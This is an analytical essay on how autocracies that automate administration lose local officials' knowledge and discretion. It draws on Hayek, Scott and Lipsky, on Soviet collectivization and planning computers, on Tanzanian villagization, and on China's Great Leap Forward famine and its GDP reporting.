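# Loss of local knowledge and discretion when autocracies automate administration

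## What local officials supply and what automation replaces

The rulers of any large country govern most of it through local officials, and software can now do part of those officials' work. Replacing officials with software is especially tempting in an autocracy, where voters cannot remove the leadership. Local officials steal, favour their friends and falsify reports. They also know things that the centre (the top leadership and its ministries) does not, and they use that knowledge in decisions such as when to leave a rule unenforced.

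Suppose about forty people sell noodles, socks and phone cases from carts near a bus station without licences. The regulations require the county official who keeps order on the streets to clear them, but she lets them trade as long as they keep the pavement passable and pack up by nine. She does this because she knows that many of them lost their jobs when a local factory closed, that two of them have brothers who would turn out if an inspector seized a cart, and that the last clearance ended with a crowd around a police van. If a camera system enforced the regulations on the same street, its software would detect each cart, find no licence in the register and issue a fine, forty times a day. Every fine would be legally correct, but the fines might well lead to the fight she was avoiding.

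### Why an autocrat would want the camera

Political scientists call what the official does forbearance, which means deliberately not enforcing a rule that the state could enforce. But from the capital, the government can't tell her from a colleague who lets the same vendors trade because each of them pays him a little every week. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting a subordinate to do what you want when they know more than you and want something else.

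Officials and their managers also have conflicting goals in democracies. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of American teachers, police officers and welfare workers, Lipsky (1980) described staff who want to get through their caseload safely and keep their autonomy, while their managers want results. He expected staff to disobey wherever the managers' rewards and sanctions were too weak to overcome this conflict.

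An autocrat has fewer remedies, because he has usually silenced the newspapers, courts and opposition parties that would otherwise expose a thieving official for him. He also has reason to distrust able subordinates, who could become dangerous rivals. So he relies on reports written by people who know what he wants to read. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how local authorities may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability, and may inflate the threat to show zeal when leaders demand vigilance.

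Software applies the same rule in every county on the same day, without an official's incentive to hire relatives or protect a career, and it can log each decision for the centre to inspect. Even sceptics such as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI may make repression cheaper, faster and more precise, at least in the short run, and that it does well at narrow tasks such as confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. But they deny that it frees a ruler from dependence on his subordinates. Officials still supply much of the data, and false figures look more authoritative when a computer produces them. Their essay relies on illustrative cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism depends on only one assumption, that officials are still held accountable for the numbers.

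### Four claims about officials

The argument against replacing local officials with automated systems is that the central government would lose things it did not know the officials provided. This argument is easy to make too vague to test, so it is divided below into four claims, each with the evidence that would disprove it.

1. **Local knowledge.** Officials know what people on the spot know about a place, its people and its circumstances, much of it never written down, and they act on it. The claim fails if the useful part is already in the records, or if officials know it and decide as if they didn't.
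2. **Rule-bending where a rule does not fit.** Officials soften or ignore a rule in cases that its drafters did not foresee. The claim fails if most of the bending serves the person who bends.
3. **Early warning of trouble.** Officials hear of anger while it is still small and pass the news upward. The claim fails if they hear it and keep quiet.
4. **Trials of new policy.** Officials try things locally that the centre has not thought of or would not risk nationwide, and the centre copies what works. The claim fails if the trials are theatre for superiors, or if the centre learns nothing from them.

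An official can supply local knowledge and discretion without supplying warnings. The official by the bus station uses her local knowledge to bend a rule, but she may well not warn her superiors about forty angry vendors, because the warning would invite questions about why she has tolerated forty illegal carts.

### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

The classic statement of the first claim is Hayek's (1945) *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argues against central economic planning. Hayek distinguishes scientific knowledge, which experts can collect, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a machine is standing idle or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts reach a central authority only as statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may be crucial to a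 particular decision. He therefore concludes that the planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

Hayek's argument is somewhat weaker when applied to administration instead of markets. He thought prices could make up for a local decision-maker's limited knowledge of the wider economy, but a ministry can't learn from prices that a street is about to riot. He also allowed that dispersed knowledge can be used when the person who holds it actively cooperates in a decision, so a centre that makes its own decisions could still use local knowledge if it listens well. And he was writing about the statistics of 1945, which lumped separate cases together. A camera network records each cart with its time and location, so some of the knowledge he thought could never reach the centre now can.

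How much local knowledge remains out of reach depends on how much of it is tacit, meaning that a person can use it but cannot fully put it into words or data. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise one face among thousands but cannot say how. The reference article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* connects the idea with the hunches and informed guesses that guide an inquiry before anyone can state a result.

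Arguments against automation often fail to distinguish knowledge that nobody has written down from knowledge that nobody could write down. A local official might know that two of the street vendors have hot-tempered brothers. Nobody has recorded this, but she could say it in one sentence, and a form with a box for remarks would capture it. Her feeling that the street has been tense since Tuesday may be what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which a person cannot fully put into words. Better data collection threatens her advantage over an automated system much more in the first case than in the second.

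In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called this sort of practical skill *metis*, a Greek word. His best example is the harbour pilot. The captain of a large ship knows navigation in general, but near port he hands control to a pilot who knows that harbour's shifting sandbars, currents and traffic. Much of what the pilot knows would be useless in another port. Scott also cites an experiment by the philosopher Charles Peirce, who had people lift two weights and judge which was heavier. With long practice they learned to detect very small differences, but they couldn't say what they were feeling.

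Scott then makes a much stronger claim, that formal order is always to some degree "parasitic on informal processes" that the formal scheme does not recognise. His evidence from ordinary workplaces is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees slow production to a crawl by following every regulation exactly. At the equipment maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the engineers' procedures, which they knew were slower than the ones they had worked out themselves. If he is right, a camera system that enforces every rule would have the same effect as a permanent work-to-rule strike.

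Scott is hard to use in defense of officials, though, because the people with metis in his book are mostly farmers, pilots and firefighters. His officials mostly impose plans from above, such as collective farms and forced resettlement. He does credit them with often recoiling from the results and coming to tolerate the informal practices that kept the plan alive. That is a more modest service than piloting a ship, and closer to what the county official does for her vendors. Scott adds that people with local knowledge usually care intensely how things turn out, as a pilot does because he is aboard the ship. An official may care less if what she has at stake is her next post.

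### Discretion

An official who knows that a rule does not fit a case can do little about it without discretion, the freedom to choose among lawful or tolerated responses. Lipsky gave the standard account of discretion. His street-level bureaucrats are officials who decide individual cases face to face, such as police officers who choose whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook, or teachers who choose whom to suspend. He held that these officials in effect make policy, because their choices add up to what the agency does.

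He argued that managers can't simply abolish this freedom. Some situations are too complicated for written instructions, and no police officer could carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Others call for a response to the particular person, and citizens want some compassion from the state as well as impartiality. Adding rules does not necessarily help. Welfare regulations in the America he studied were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only apply them selectively. Automation removes little discretion from posts such as traffic duty, which he conceded involve little to begin with.

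Lipsky describes one case in which bending the rules is especially easy to defend. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission. Doctors appear to have put patients on the admission list even when they thought the patients needed treatment but not a bed. After the hospitals created an outpatient category, one of them took in 148 people under it within five months. Its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved from the old category to the new one. Lipsky infers the doctors' motive from these changes, and it is hard to think of a better explanation. If software had enforced the original rule, the hospitals would have had to turn those patients away or give them beds they did not need.

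Lipsky's next example is less flattering. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule meant to stop its staff from deciding where tenants were placed. According to Lipsky, staff used existing provisions to get around it. Both cases come from a democracy, where patients and tenants could complain to a congressman or a newspaper.

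### Three kinds of automation

"Automation" covers several different things, and an objection that is fatal to one may hardly touch another.

A rule-based system applies fixed, written conditions to recorded data. If a cart is present and no licence is on file, for example, it issues a fine. It takes in only the fields its designers chose. The labour economist David Autor writes in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (February 2024) that conventional programs carry out explicit rules cheaply and almost without error, but that a programmer has to specify every step, branch and exception in advance. Such a system fails when the records are wrong or when a case arises that nobody foresaw. It also fails where the rules contradict each other, because the programmer must then settle once, for everyone, what officials used to settle case by case.

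The street-vendor example belongs mainly here. Detecting a cart in a video image requires a model trained on earlier images, but fining the owner requires only a rule. The example involves no technical error, because the vendors have no licences, and a more accurate camera would lead to more fines.

A predictive model estimates a risk or a value from patterns in past data. It takes in records of earlier cases and produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the state acts. Set that threshold low and the model yields more false positives, harmless cases wrongly flagged. Set it high and it yields more false negatives, real cases missed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and it is at its worst when the thing sought is rare. Let *p* be the share of real threats in the population, *s* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the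 share of harmless people it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In their example, one person in ten thousand is a real threat and the model is 99 percent accurate. If 99 percent accurate means that the model flags 99 percent of threats (*s* = 0.99) and 1 percent of harmless people (*f* = 0.01), then among a million people it flags 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 harmless people, so about one flag in a hundred is right.

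They conclude that no improvement in AI can remove the trade-off, and that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. The arithmetic doesn't fully support this. A better model can reduce both kinds of error together, and if *f* fell to about one in ten thousand, half of the flags in this example would be correct. Whether any state could reach that rate depends on its data, and their arguments about data are stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the model flags, and officials doctor the records used to train it. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on how common the target is. If a third of the carts on a street are unlicensed, the example's original error rates make 98 percent of the flags correct.

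Unusual cases are a separate weakness of automation. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, argues that algorithmic tools govern through statistical regularities and so can mishandle people who do not resemble the average case. He is concerned with citizens' claim to individual consideration in democracies. An autocrat may not care about that claim, but he does have to care if mishandling an unusual case starts a riot.

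A language-model agent is an AI system that uses a large language model to read a case, reason in text and take actions. It can take in whatever somebody has put into words, such as the complaint, the statute or the inspector's notes. Autor contrasts learned systems like these with older programs. He writes that learned systems pick up tacit knowledge from examples, but that AI "does not respect rules" and is untrustworthy with facts and numbers. That criticism described the models of early 2024 and is the part most likely to be out of date. The point about tacit knowledge matters more here, because it weakens the old argument that no machine can have any. An agent that read about the factory closure might well propose a warning instead of a fine.

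The agent would still have no information about the brothers unless someone had mentioned them in the file. It can go wrong by supplying a plausible but false reason, departing from a rule the centre wanted followed, or relying on a report that an official has falsified. An agent with enough latitude to spare the vendors also lacks the strict obedience that made automation attractive to the autocrat.

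A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, criticises practitioners who convert written procedures into data and then train a model to relearn the procedures from that data. This is a roundabout way to automate a rule. For a state it could also be harmful, because past decisions reflect favours and bribes as well as the rule, and a model trained on them may learn both.

### China's ladder, and how cadres climb it

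Most of the evidence on this comes from China, which has four levels of administration below the centre: provinces, cities, some 2,800 counties and urban districts, and then townships in the countryside and subdistricts in built-up areas. A "city" in this sense is a large territory that usually contains several counties and a good deal of farmland. Below the urban subdistrict is the residents' community, which is formally a self-governing body but in practice delivers instructions from above to people's doors. Each level has both a party and a government organisation, and the party secretary outranks the head of government.

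A cadre is an official of the ruling party or its state. Each level generally appoints and grades the leading cadres of the level just below. Superiors set targets, many of them numerical, and score the results. Some targets earn points, while others work as vetoes, so failing one can cancel credit for everything else. Stability maintenance, the party-state's term for preventing and ending protest and unrest, has long been a veto target. Personnel rules generally keep a county's party secretary and head of government from serving in the county where they grew up, so township staff and community workers below them have much of the local knowledge.

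Good scores seem to help officials' careers, though not equally. *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim) studied provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted, and the link was stronger for those who had once worked in the same branch of government as a top politician. This is a correlation, and well-connected leaders may have received easier provinces. *Does Performance Matter?* (Landry, Lü and Duan, 2018) looked at lower levels of government and found that economic performance counts for more among local leaders far from the core of power, while loyalty matters most near the top.

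So the pressure to produce good numbers is strong in the counties, close to where the local knowledge is. A brawl between vendors and inspectors would count against the official by the bus station. The monthly returns record forty fines a day, but they don't record a brawl she prevented or the judgement it took. She may even welcome the camera, because if a brawl does break out she can say that the fines were automatic.

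## State plans that ignored local knowledge, from villagization to Soviet computers

States tried to govern without local judgement long before they had cameras or databases. Scott gives the best-known explanation of what went wrong, and his two largest cases are Soviet collectivization and the resettlement of Tanzania's farmers in the 1970s. Neither involved computers, but the Soviet Union later installed thousands of them in factories and ministries, and that attempt is the closer precedent for automated administration.

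### How Scott explains the failures

Officials have to tax, conscript and police people they will never meet, so they reduce those people and their property to a few categories that fit in a register. Scott calls this making a society legible. Early modern treasuries, for example, recorded a forest as the revenue its timber would bring in each year. That figure left out the leaves people fed to their cattle, the bark they used for medicine and the sap they made into resin. Simplifying is not wrong in itself, and Scott remarks in the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism* that a city map showing every pothole and bush would be nearly as large as the city.

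The trouble starts when a government has enough power to make the world match its register. Suppose three families take turns using a pasture, but a land survey has room for only one owner per field. Because the law enforces the register's categories, the family whose name the surveyor writes down can now go to court and shut the other two out.

People then lose the practices that the categories leave out. Tanzanian coffee growers often planted bananas and beans among their coffee. Agricultural officers pressed them to grow each crop alone in straight rows, which made fields much easier to inspect and yields easier to calculate. Evidence was already mounting that some kinds of mixed planting were productive and ecologically sound. But officials whose forms had never recorded mixed planting could hardly learn from them what the farmers had given up.

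Most simplifications do limited harm, and Scott counts them among the ordinary tools of public health and poor relief. In his view a full-scale disaster needs four conditions at once:

1. Officials are reordering society according to simplified categories.
2. They believe in what he calls high modernism, an uncritical faith that experts armed with science can redesign how people live and work.
3. The state is authoritarian, and is willing and able to force the design on people.
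4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

(The chapter on high modernism lists only three conditions because he treats the simplifying and the faith as a single aspiration.) He writes that in parliamentary democracies, planners with the same faith had to negotiate with organised citizens, which could lead to useful reform.

An autocracy that automates street fines today meets the two political conditions, but its leaders may not want to remake society. If Scott is right, the automation should cause considerable local damage but not a famine.

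### Soviet collectivization

The Soviet leadership knew very little about the villages it set out to reorganise. At the time of the revolution, the party had 494 peasant members in all of Russia. Village communes had long understated their farmland to look too poor to tax, so the census of 1917 underestimated the country's arable land by about 15 percent. The new government then largely destroyed the old apparatus of local officials and farming specialists, who had at least managed to collect some taxes and grain.

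In late 1929 the Soviet leadership decided to force the whole peasantry into large collective and state farms. Stalin could not rely on the village councils to do it, so he sent in 25,000 urban party members and workers with the power to requisition grain and arrest anyone who resisted. In the Urals, twelve agronomists spent twenty days drawing up a production plan for a commune that did not yet exist, without leaving their offices. In the west, planners divided an 80,000-hectare scheme on a map into 32 equal square farms, ignoring the villages, rivers and swamps on the land. One collective farm was ordered to plough up the meadows that fed its livestock. Another could meet its hay target only by counting quicksand as hayfield.

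Peasants fought back, and the country lost more than half its livestock to slaughter. In 1931 the state confiscated roughly 63 percent of the harvest. A great famine followed. Scott (1998) cites estimates of the dead ranging from 3 or 4 million to more than 20 million. Millions more fled to the cities or the frontier, and from 1939 the government forcibly moved over half a million people who still lived on outlying farmsteads. For the next half-century, yields per hectare of many crops stagnated or stayed below 1920s levels.

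### Villagization in Tanzania

Tanzania is in some ways a fairer test of Scott's theory, because its government was not hostile to its farmers. At independence, about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived scattered. President Julius Nyerere wanted them in villages, where the state could give them schools, clinics and clean water, and where they would eventually farm together, using tractors. He called the villages *ujamaa*, meaning socialist cooperatives. At first he insisted that nobody should be forced to join one. Few people did, and in December 1973 he made village living compulsory.

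Officials warned families that only those who moved peacefully would get famine relief. The army and militia supplied the trucks, and the authorities burned many houses so that people could not go back. Scott estimates that at least 5 million people were relocated. Nyerere reported that about 2 million people lived in villages in 1973, 9.1 million in June 1975 and 13.1 million later, and he claimed that about 70 percent of Tanzanians had moved homes in roughly three years. His village figures rose by about 11 million, more than double Scott's minimum. Officials in a few regions relabelled existing settlements as planned villages, which probably explains some of the gap.

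The planners made mistakes that any local farmer could have pointed out. In a trial in the Dodoma region, they had one day to plan each village, and the national campaign left them even less time. They favoured sites along main roads, which officials could reach easily. About 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent farming. The planners also moved people off land that flooded every year, although their crops depended on the flood. Many farmers now lived too far from their fields to guard them against pests.

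Food production suffered badly, and Tanzania had to import huge quantities of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere said the 1.2 billion shillings spent on imports would have bought every family a cow. But the imports began the year before most of the moves, so villagization can't account for all of them.

Officials were also under pressure to move quickly, and may have known quite well what was wrong with the sites they chose. One said he had planned to proceed selectively, but dropped the plan when he heard that a neighbouring region had nearly finished and his own had not started. His superiors were praising the fast movers, and he asked who "would have wished to lag behind". A truckload of angry people dumped beside some surveyors' stakes counted as a village just as a working one did. In some places officials had a house taken down and rebuilt fifty feet away to line it up with its neighbours.

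### Whether missing knowledge was the cause

A simpler explanation of the Soviet famine is that the state took the food. The historians Sheila Fitzpatrick and Robert Conquest, who disagree about much else, both describe collectivization mainly as a way to get grain out of the peasants. Scott accepts this, and concedes that collectivization was a qualified success for that purpose, because the state got enough grain to industrialise quickly. Better local knowledge in Moscow might well have made things worse for the villages, because they had protected themselves for generations by hiding land from officials, and a government with accurate figures could have taken more.

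Scott also calls the failure of Soviet agriculture "overdetermined", and mentions Stalin's obsessions, wartime conscription, the weather and the false biology of Trofim Lysenko. Of the three problems he lists with the collective farms themselves, only one concerns knowledge, namely that the planning system could not respond to local conditions. The other two are that peasants who were in effect unfree dragged their feet, and that officials had little incentive to adapt to the people they governed.

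Schemes that had bad information but no terror help separate the two explanations a little. Scott describes one in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, just after the Second World War. The British colonial government and a Unilever subsidiary planned to clear 3 million acres and grow peanuts on a mechanised farm. They deliberately bypassed African smallholders, so neither peasant resistance nor grain seizures can explain the failure. The planners allowed nine weeks for surveying, did much of it from the air, and ran no trials. The clay soil turned out to set hard in the dry season, the rain was irregular, and the machinery did not suit the ground. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer nuts than they had sown.

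A lack of local knowledge can ruin a scheme by itself, as it did in Tanganyika, where it wasted money. Bad planning led to mass death only when combined with armed confiscation. The same is probably true of the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, which Scott puts in the same class as collectivization.

Specialists on Africa have raised other objections. In *Self reliance and the state*, Lal (2014) objects to treating the failings of villagization as generic to modern states that pursue development, and connects this habit with a growing suspicion of the national state as such. Leander Schneider disputes the explanation that officials were merely looking after themselves. According to the bookseller Blackwell's summary, his book on villagization focuses instead on the ideas and practices that gave officials the authority to direct peasants' lives. If Schneider is right, a government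 could not have fixed the campaign just by changing what it rewarded officials for, because many of them sincerely thought they knew best.

Many autocrats would count some of the policy's long-run effects as successes, even if harvests suffered. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022), in *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, compared Tanzanians with more and less exposure to the policy, based on where they lived and how old they were. According to the paper's appendix, exposure varied by place partly because the government left enforcement to local officials, who pursued it with varying conviction. Decades later, the more exposed groups identified more strongly with the nation, saw the state as more legitimate and were more likely to marry across ethnic lines. They also demanded less democratic accountability. The study attributes these effects mainly to changes in what schools taught.

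Some standardising schemes work. Scott accepts that central direction may be the best way to run space exploration, flood control or the fight against an epidemic. Even the collective farms did reasonably well with wheat, rye and barley, but they did badly with fruit, vegetables and eggs, most of which came from their members' tiny private plots. Wheat needs little care between sowing and harvest, whereas raspberries need a particular soil, yearly pruning and several pickings by hand, and they spoil within days. Administrative work probably varies in the same way, with standard rules better suited to paying a pension to everyone over a certain age than to settling a quarrel between street vendors and shopkeepers.

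### Glushkov's national network

By the late 1950s central planning was becoming unwieldy, and some Soviet scientists thought computers could rescue it. They were enthusiasts for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in systems such as machines, animals and economies. Citing the economist Martin Cave, the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), a study by an outside contractor, describes how the engineer Aksel Berg and his allies began to argue that the state could computerise the whole process of national planning. William Conyngham, another specialist cited in the study, considered this the main organising idea of Soviet management science for the next two decades, although the cyberneticians disagreed about how far it could go.

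In 1959, Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, proposed a network linking computers in large factories and government agencies. According to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev never backed it. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, then developed a much larger plan, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. It was to join every major unit of the economy in one system for accounting, planning and management. As specified in later analyses, the underlying network would have needed 200 regional computer centres shared by many users, 2,500 centres belonging to branches of industry, and 22,000 others.

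Glushkov estimated that OGAS would cost at least 100 billion roubles and expected the savings to repay this fivefold, according to the P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. The leadership refused him the money on 1 October 1970. The CIA study reports that the party congress approved the OGAS concept the following year, while the P2P Foundation's page reports that it endorsed only more local systems. Both could be true if the congress approved the idea and the money went to separate systems in factories and ministries.

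Glushkov's main opponents were the industrial ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan, the state planning committee. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* attributes the two central agencies' resistance to fear of losing influence, and the CIA study describes them competing for control of the computer network from the start. The ministries had reason to resist because they bargained with Gosplan over targets and supplies using figures it could not easily check, and a shared network would have given Gosplan access to their records.

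In *InterNyet*, Gerovitch (2008) follows these proposals as party and government agencies debated and revised them. He argues that they failed because the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Benjamin Peters came to a similar view in his history of the Soviet networks, writing that the story has far less to do with technology than with institutions, politics and economics (quoted in Yee's 2017 review).

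Neither historian's argument implies that OGAS would have worked if the ministries had given in. The Soviet Union did build thousands of smaller systems, and their record suggests what a national network would have had to work with.

### What the factory computers did

Soviet organisations had installed about 400 "automated management systems", or ASUs, by 1970. D. G. Zhimerin, a former minister under Stalin who came out of retirement to run the programme, planned about 2,400 more by 1975. He admitted that "work is proceeding weakly" at several hundred of the organisations responsible, as Holland (1972) reported in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*.

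By the end of 1985 official statistics listed 3,672 systems for managing enterprises and another 4,651 for controlling production processes. The management systems covered just over 8 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises, but about a third of those with more than 500 employees. In the early 1980s factories were adding process-control systems almost three times as fast as management systems, perhaps because a system that regulates machinery threatens the director less than one that checks his accounts. The state expected to spend 24.5 billion roubles on computing of all kinds between 1966 and 1985, about a quarter of what Glushkov had asked for.

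The management systems mostly did arithmetic that clerks had done before. In the 1970s accounting made up 40 to 50 percent of their calculations, and planning about 40 percent. The software took the yearly output target a factory received from its ministry, broke it down into quantities of parts and subassemblies, estimated the materials needed, tracked stock and totalled the results for the ministry's reports. This saved considerable labour. The yearly plan of one large electrical factory in Moscow contained about 4 million data items, and a planning department could take six months to draw up such a plan by hand. Few factories used computers to find the best possible plan, although that was supposed to be their main attraction.

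The factory's departments supplied the data on paper forms, often the same ones as before, and keypunch operators copied the figures onto cards or paper tape, making many errors. Hardly any instruments on the shop floor fed readings straight into the computer. According to the CIA study, this was partly because the instrument industry was weak and partly because managers did not want such devices. With continuous measurement and good software, a director would stand, in the study's words, "naked before his critics".

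Soviet factory directors had reason to hide their full capacity, because planners usually set next year's target by adding to this year's result, and a factory that revealed what it could produce would get a harder target. Supplies were short, so directors asked for more material than they needed. When output fell behind, they reported some of the following month's output early, and when supplies failed to arrive, they paid workers who had nothing to do. According to the CIA study, these distortions were often small but could determine whether a factory met its plan. The early computer systems did little to expose them, because each department's program kept separate files, and the figures in one did not have to match those in another. Most printouts listed basic quantities without comparing them, just as the old reports had.

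Some of this was ordinary dishonesty, but some of it was what Scott means by the informal practices that keep a bad plan working. A factory with a secret stock of steel could keep running when a delivery failed to come. The CIA study gives the example of a foreman who fulfils the plan by using less metal in each item than the official norm and making more items, which may or may not suit the customer. The computer held only the norm, so it scheduled fewer items, and the foreman couldn't change the entry without going through the bureaucracy. A Soviet participant in a discussion of these systems said that there were two planning mechanisms, the real one and the official one, and that designers had built everything around the official one. If the computers had enforced the official one strictly, the factories might have stopped working altogether.

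Computer output could even make a false figure more useful to a factory. Ministries were beginning to demand detailed calculations before they would increase a factory's supplies, and printouts carried some authority. According to the study, a ministry that trusted computerised requests would in effect have allowed its factories to inflate them.

Joining the systems together was harder still. According to a history quoted by the magazine Reason, the ministries were like separate fiefdoms that would not share information or decision-making power, so each built a system incompatible with the rest. Factories also could not buy ready-made software, so they wrote their own and documented it poorly. Few of their computers had a direct link to a ministry or regional network, and many of those that did needed expensive dedicated lines. These links mostly ran up and down the hierarchy. They carried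 reports to superiors but did not help a factory find out when its supplier would deliver.

Computerisation didn't reduce the paperwork. *Cybernetics Behind the Curtain* quotes a passage from Gerovitch in which the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from roughly 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A two-hundredfold increase is so large that the two figures may well count different things. A more believable detail from the same passage is that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start producing an ordinary flat iron.

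### Which limits have gone

Soviet computers were poor. The most widely used mainframes broke down about once a week, and terminals and large disk drives were scarce. In 1980 the Central Statistical Administration still did about 40 percent of its work without computers. These limits no longer matter, since any government can now buy more than enough computing power to process every form Soviet factories filled in. Incompatible file formats are also much less of an obstacle now.

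But hardware was not the main obstacle even then. According to the CIA study, by the mid-1980s users had stopped naming it as their chief concern, and existing computers were running at less than half capacity. Data collection has only partly changed since. A camera or an electricity meter can now record directly, without the pressure of a target, what a keypunch operator once copied from a form. This helps with anything a sensor can measure, but not where an official still types in the number or where the important fact is the foreman's reason for departing from the norm.

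Faster computers alone have not changed the incentives. The L'vov television factory had one of the best management systems in the country and tracked production to the minute, but its supplies came on a schedule that was accurate only to within three or four months, so it lost almost as much working time as before. The Barnaul radio factory gave its ministry accurate computer reports of what it needed, but the ministry went on cutting its requests, so a director who heard about this would have had little reason to start reporting truthfully.

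The Ministry of the Fish Industry, by contrast, let trawler captains choose among the plans its software calculated instead of imposing the best one. The plans they chose were 3 to 4 percent better than those made by traditional methods, but still 7 to 8 percent short of the optimum.

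## Whether local officials told the centre what they knew

Soviet factory directors knew what their plants could produce and hid it from the ministries. If local officials elsewhere also hid what they knew, an autocrat who replaces them with software loses fewer warnings than the officials' defenders suppose, because most warnings never reached him. Evidence from China mostly suggests that local officials there did withhold information, though they passed on some bad news, especially about other people.

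Officials have an obvious reason to keep quiet, because superiors grade them on reports that they or their staff write. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, considers this problem especially severe in China, because superiors there rely heavily on GDP growth figures and have few other sources to check them against.

Reports also tend to go up one level at a time. If officials at each of China's four levels of government below the centre passed on 70% of the bad news they had, only about a quarter of the bad news known to township officials would reach the capital.

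### Grain quotas in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and organise its peasants into communes. The communes stored the harvest. Each autumn the state took part of it for the cities, export and reserves, and communal kitchens fed the villagers from the rest. From 1959 to 1961, between 16.5 and 45 million people died, mostly in the countryside.

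The familiar explanation is that local leaders falsely reported record harvests to please their superiors, the state took grain based on those reports, and the villages starved. This explanation came from the central government, which had an obvious interest in blaming local leaders.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that excessive procurement alone can't explain the famine. They estimate that the countryside still had about 2,329 calories per person per day after the state's purchases in 1959. They put the minimum needed to prevent deaths at 804, and the amount needed for heavy labour and healthy children at 1,871. So the countryside as a whole had enough food, and some places must have kept far too little of it.

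The places that kept too little food were often those that grew the most. During the famine, and only then, death rates were higher where food production per head was higher. Meng and colleagues attribute this to two features of the quotas. The state took a larger share from productive regions because it aimed to take whatever villagers did not need for food and seed. It also set each region's quota in advance, and because verifying a harvest often took more than a year, the quotas reflected harvests from two or more years before.

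Their worked example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to survive. In one year out of five, both regions' harvests fall by 20 percent. The government sets quotas that would give each place 134 tons on average, and it does not change them when harvests fall.

| Tons of grain (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
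| Harvest, bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed transfer | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat, normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat, bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, region A starves, although it grew almost 50% more grain than region B and the country has enough for everyone. Region A lost 50 tons and region B lost 34, but neither region's quota fell.

To test this, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest the government would have expected in each province by projecting the harvest of two years earlier forward at its recent average growth rate. They call the expected harvest minus the actual one, per head, the production gap. Death rates rose with the gap wherever it was positive. They then compared the deaths their model predicts at the actual gaps with those it predicts if every gap were zero, and concluded that the procurement system accounts for 32 to 43 percent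 of the famine's deaths.

They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It covers 19 provinces whose officials were falsifying figures at the time, so they reconstructed harvests from weather, land and population instead. They also checked the pattern across counties by counting how many people born around the famine were still alive in 1990. The association with productivity is well supported, but the exact percentage depends on a guess about how planners forecast harvests.

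Exaggerated reports could still have made things worse by leading the government to expect a larger harvest. An earlier study by Kung and Chen, which Meng and colleagues cite, attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to the political radicalism that drove up procurement in some provinces.

A more flexible quota would have helped only if someone had told the centre promptly and honestly how bad the harvest was. Local leaders knew, but they had reasons to lie. Many had long under-reported their harvests to win support among the peasants, keep grain for themselves, or hold down the next target. Others exaggerated to win promotion. Meng and colleagues suggest that fixed quotas were partly a defence against this, because officials have less reason to falsify this year's report if it doesn't affect the quota. If so, the centre gave up local knowledge about the harvest partly because it couldn't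 trust the people who had it.

The centre also rejected some accurate warnings. Mao and his followers refused to believe reports of low output. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine with the other leaders, but they ignored it in that autumn's procurement. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died.

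### Growth figures

After Mao, economic growth replaced grain as the number that mattered most to a cadre's career. Provincial leaders announce a growth target and almost always beat it. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes a working paper in which many provinces report growth just above the target and very few just below it. Some of those leaders may really have raised growth enough to beat the target, so the pattern does not prove fraud.

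The political scientist Jeremy Wallace used a better test, comparing reported GDP with electricity use across Chinese provinces. Electricity use normally rises and falls with GDP but attracts far less attention, so officials have less reason to falsify it. He found that reported GDP growth exceeded electricity growth by more in years when a province's leadership changed. Shifts in the mix of industries could also separate the two series, but they have no obvious link to the timing of leadership changes. Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* cautions that distortion around leadership changes need not mean the figures are wrong over the long run.

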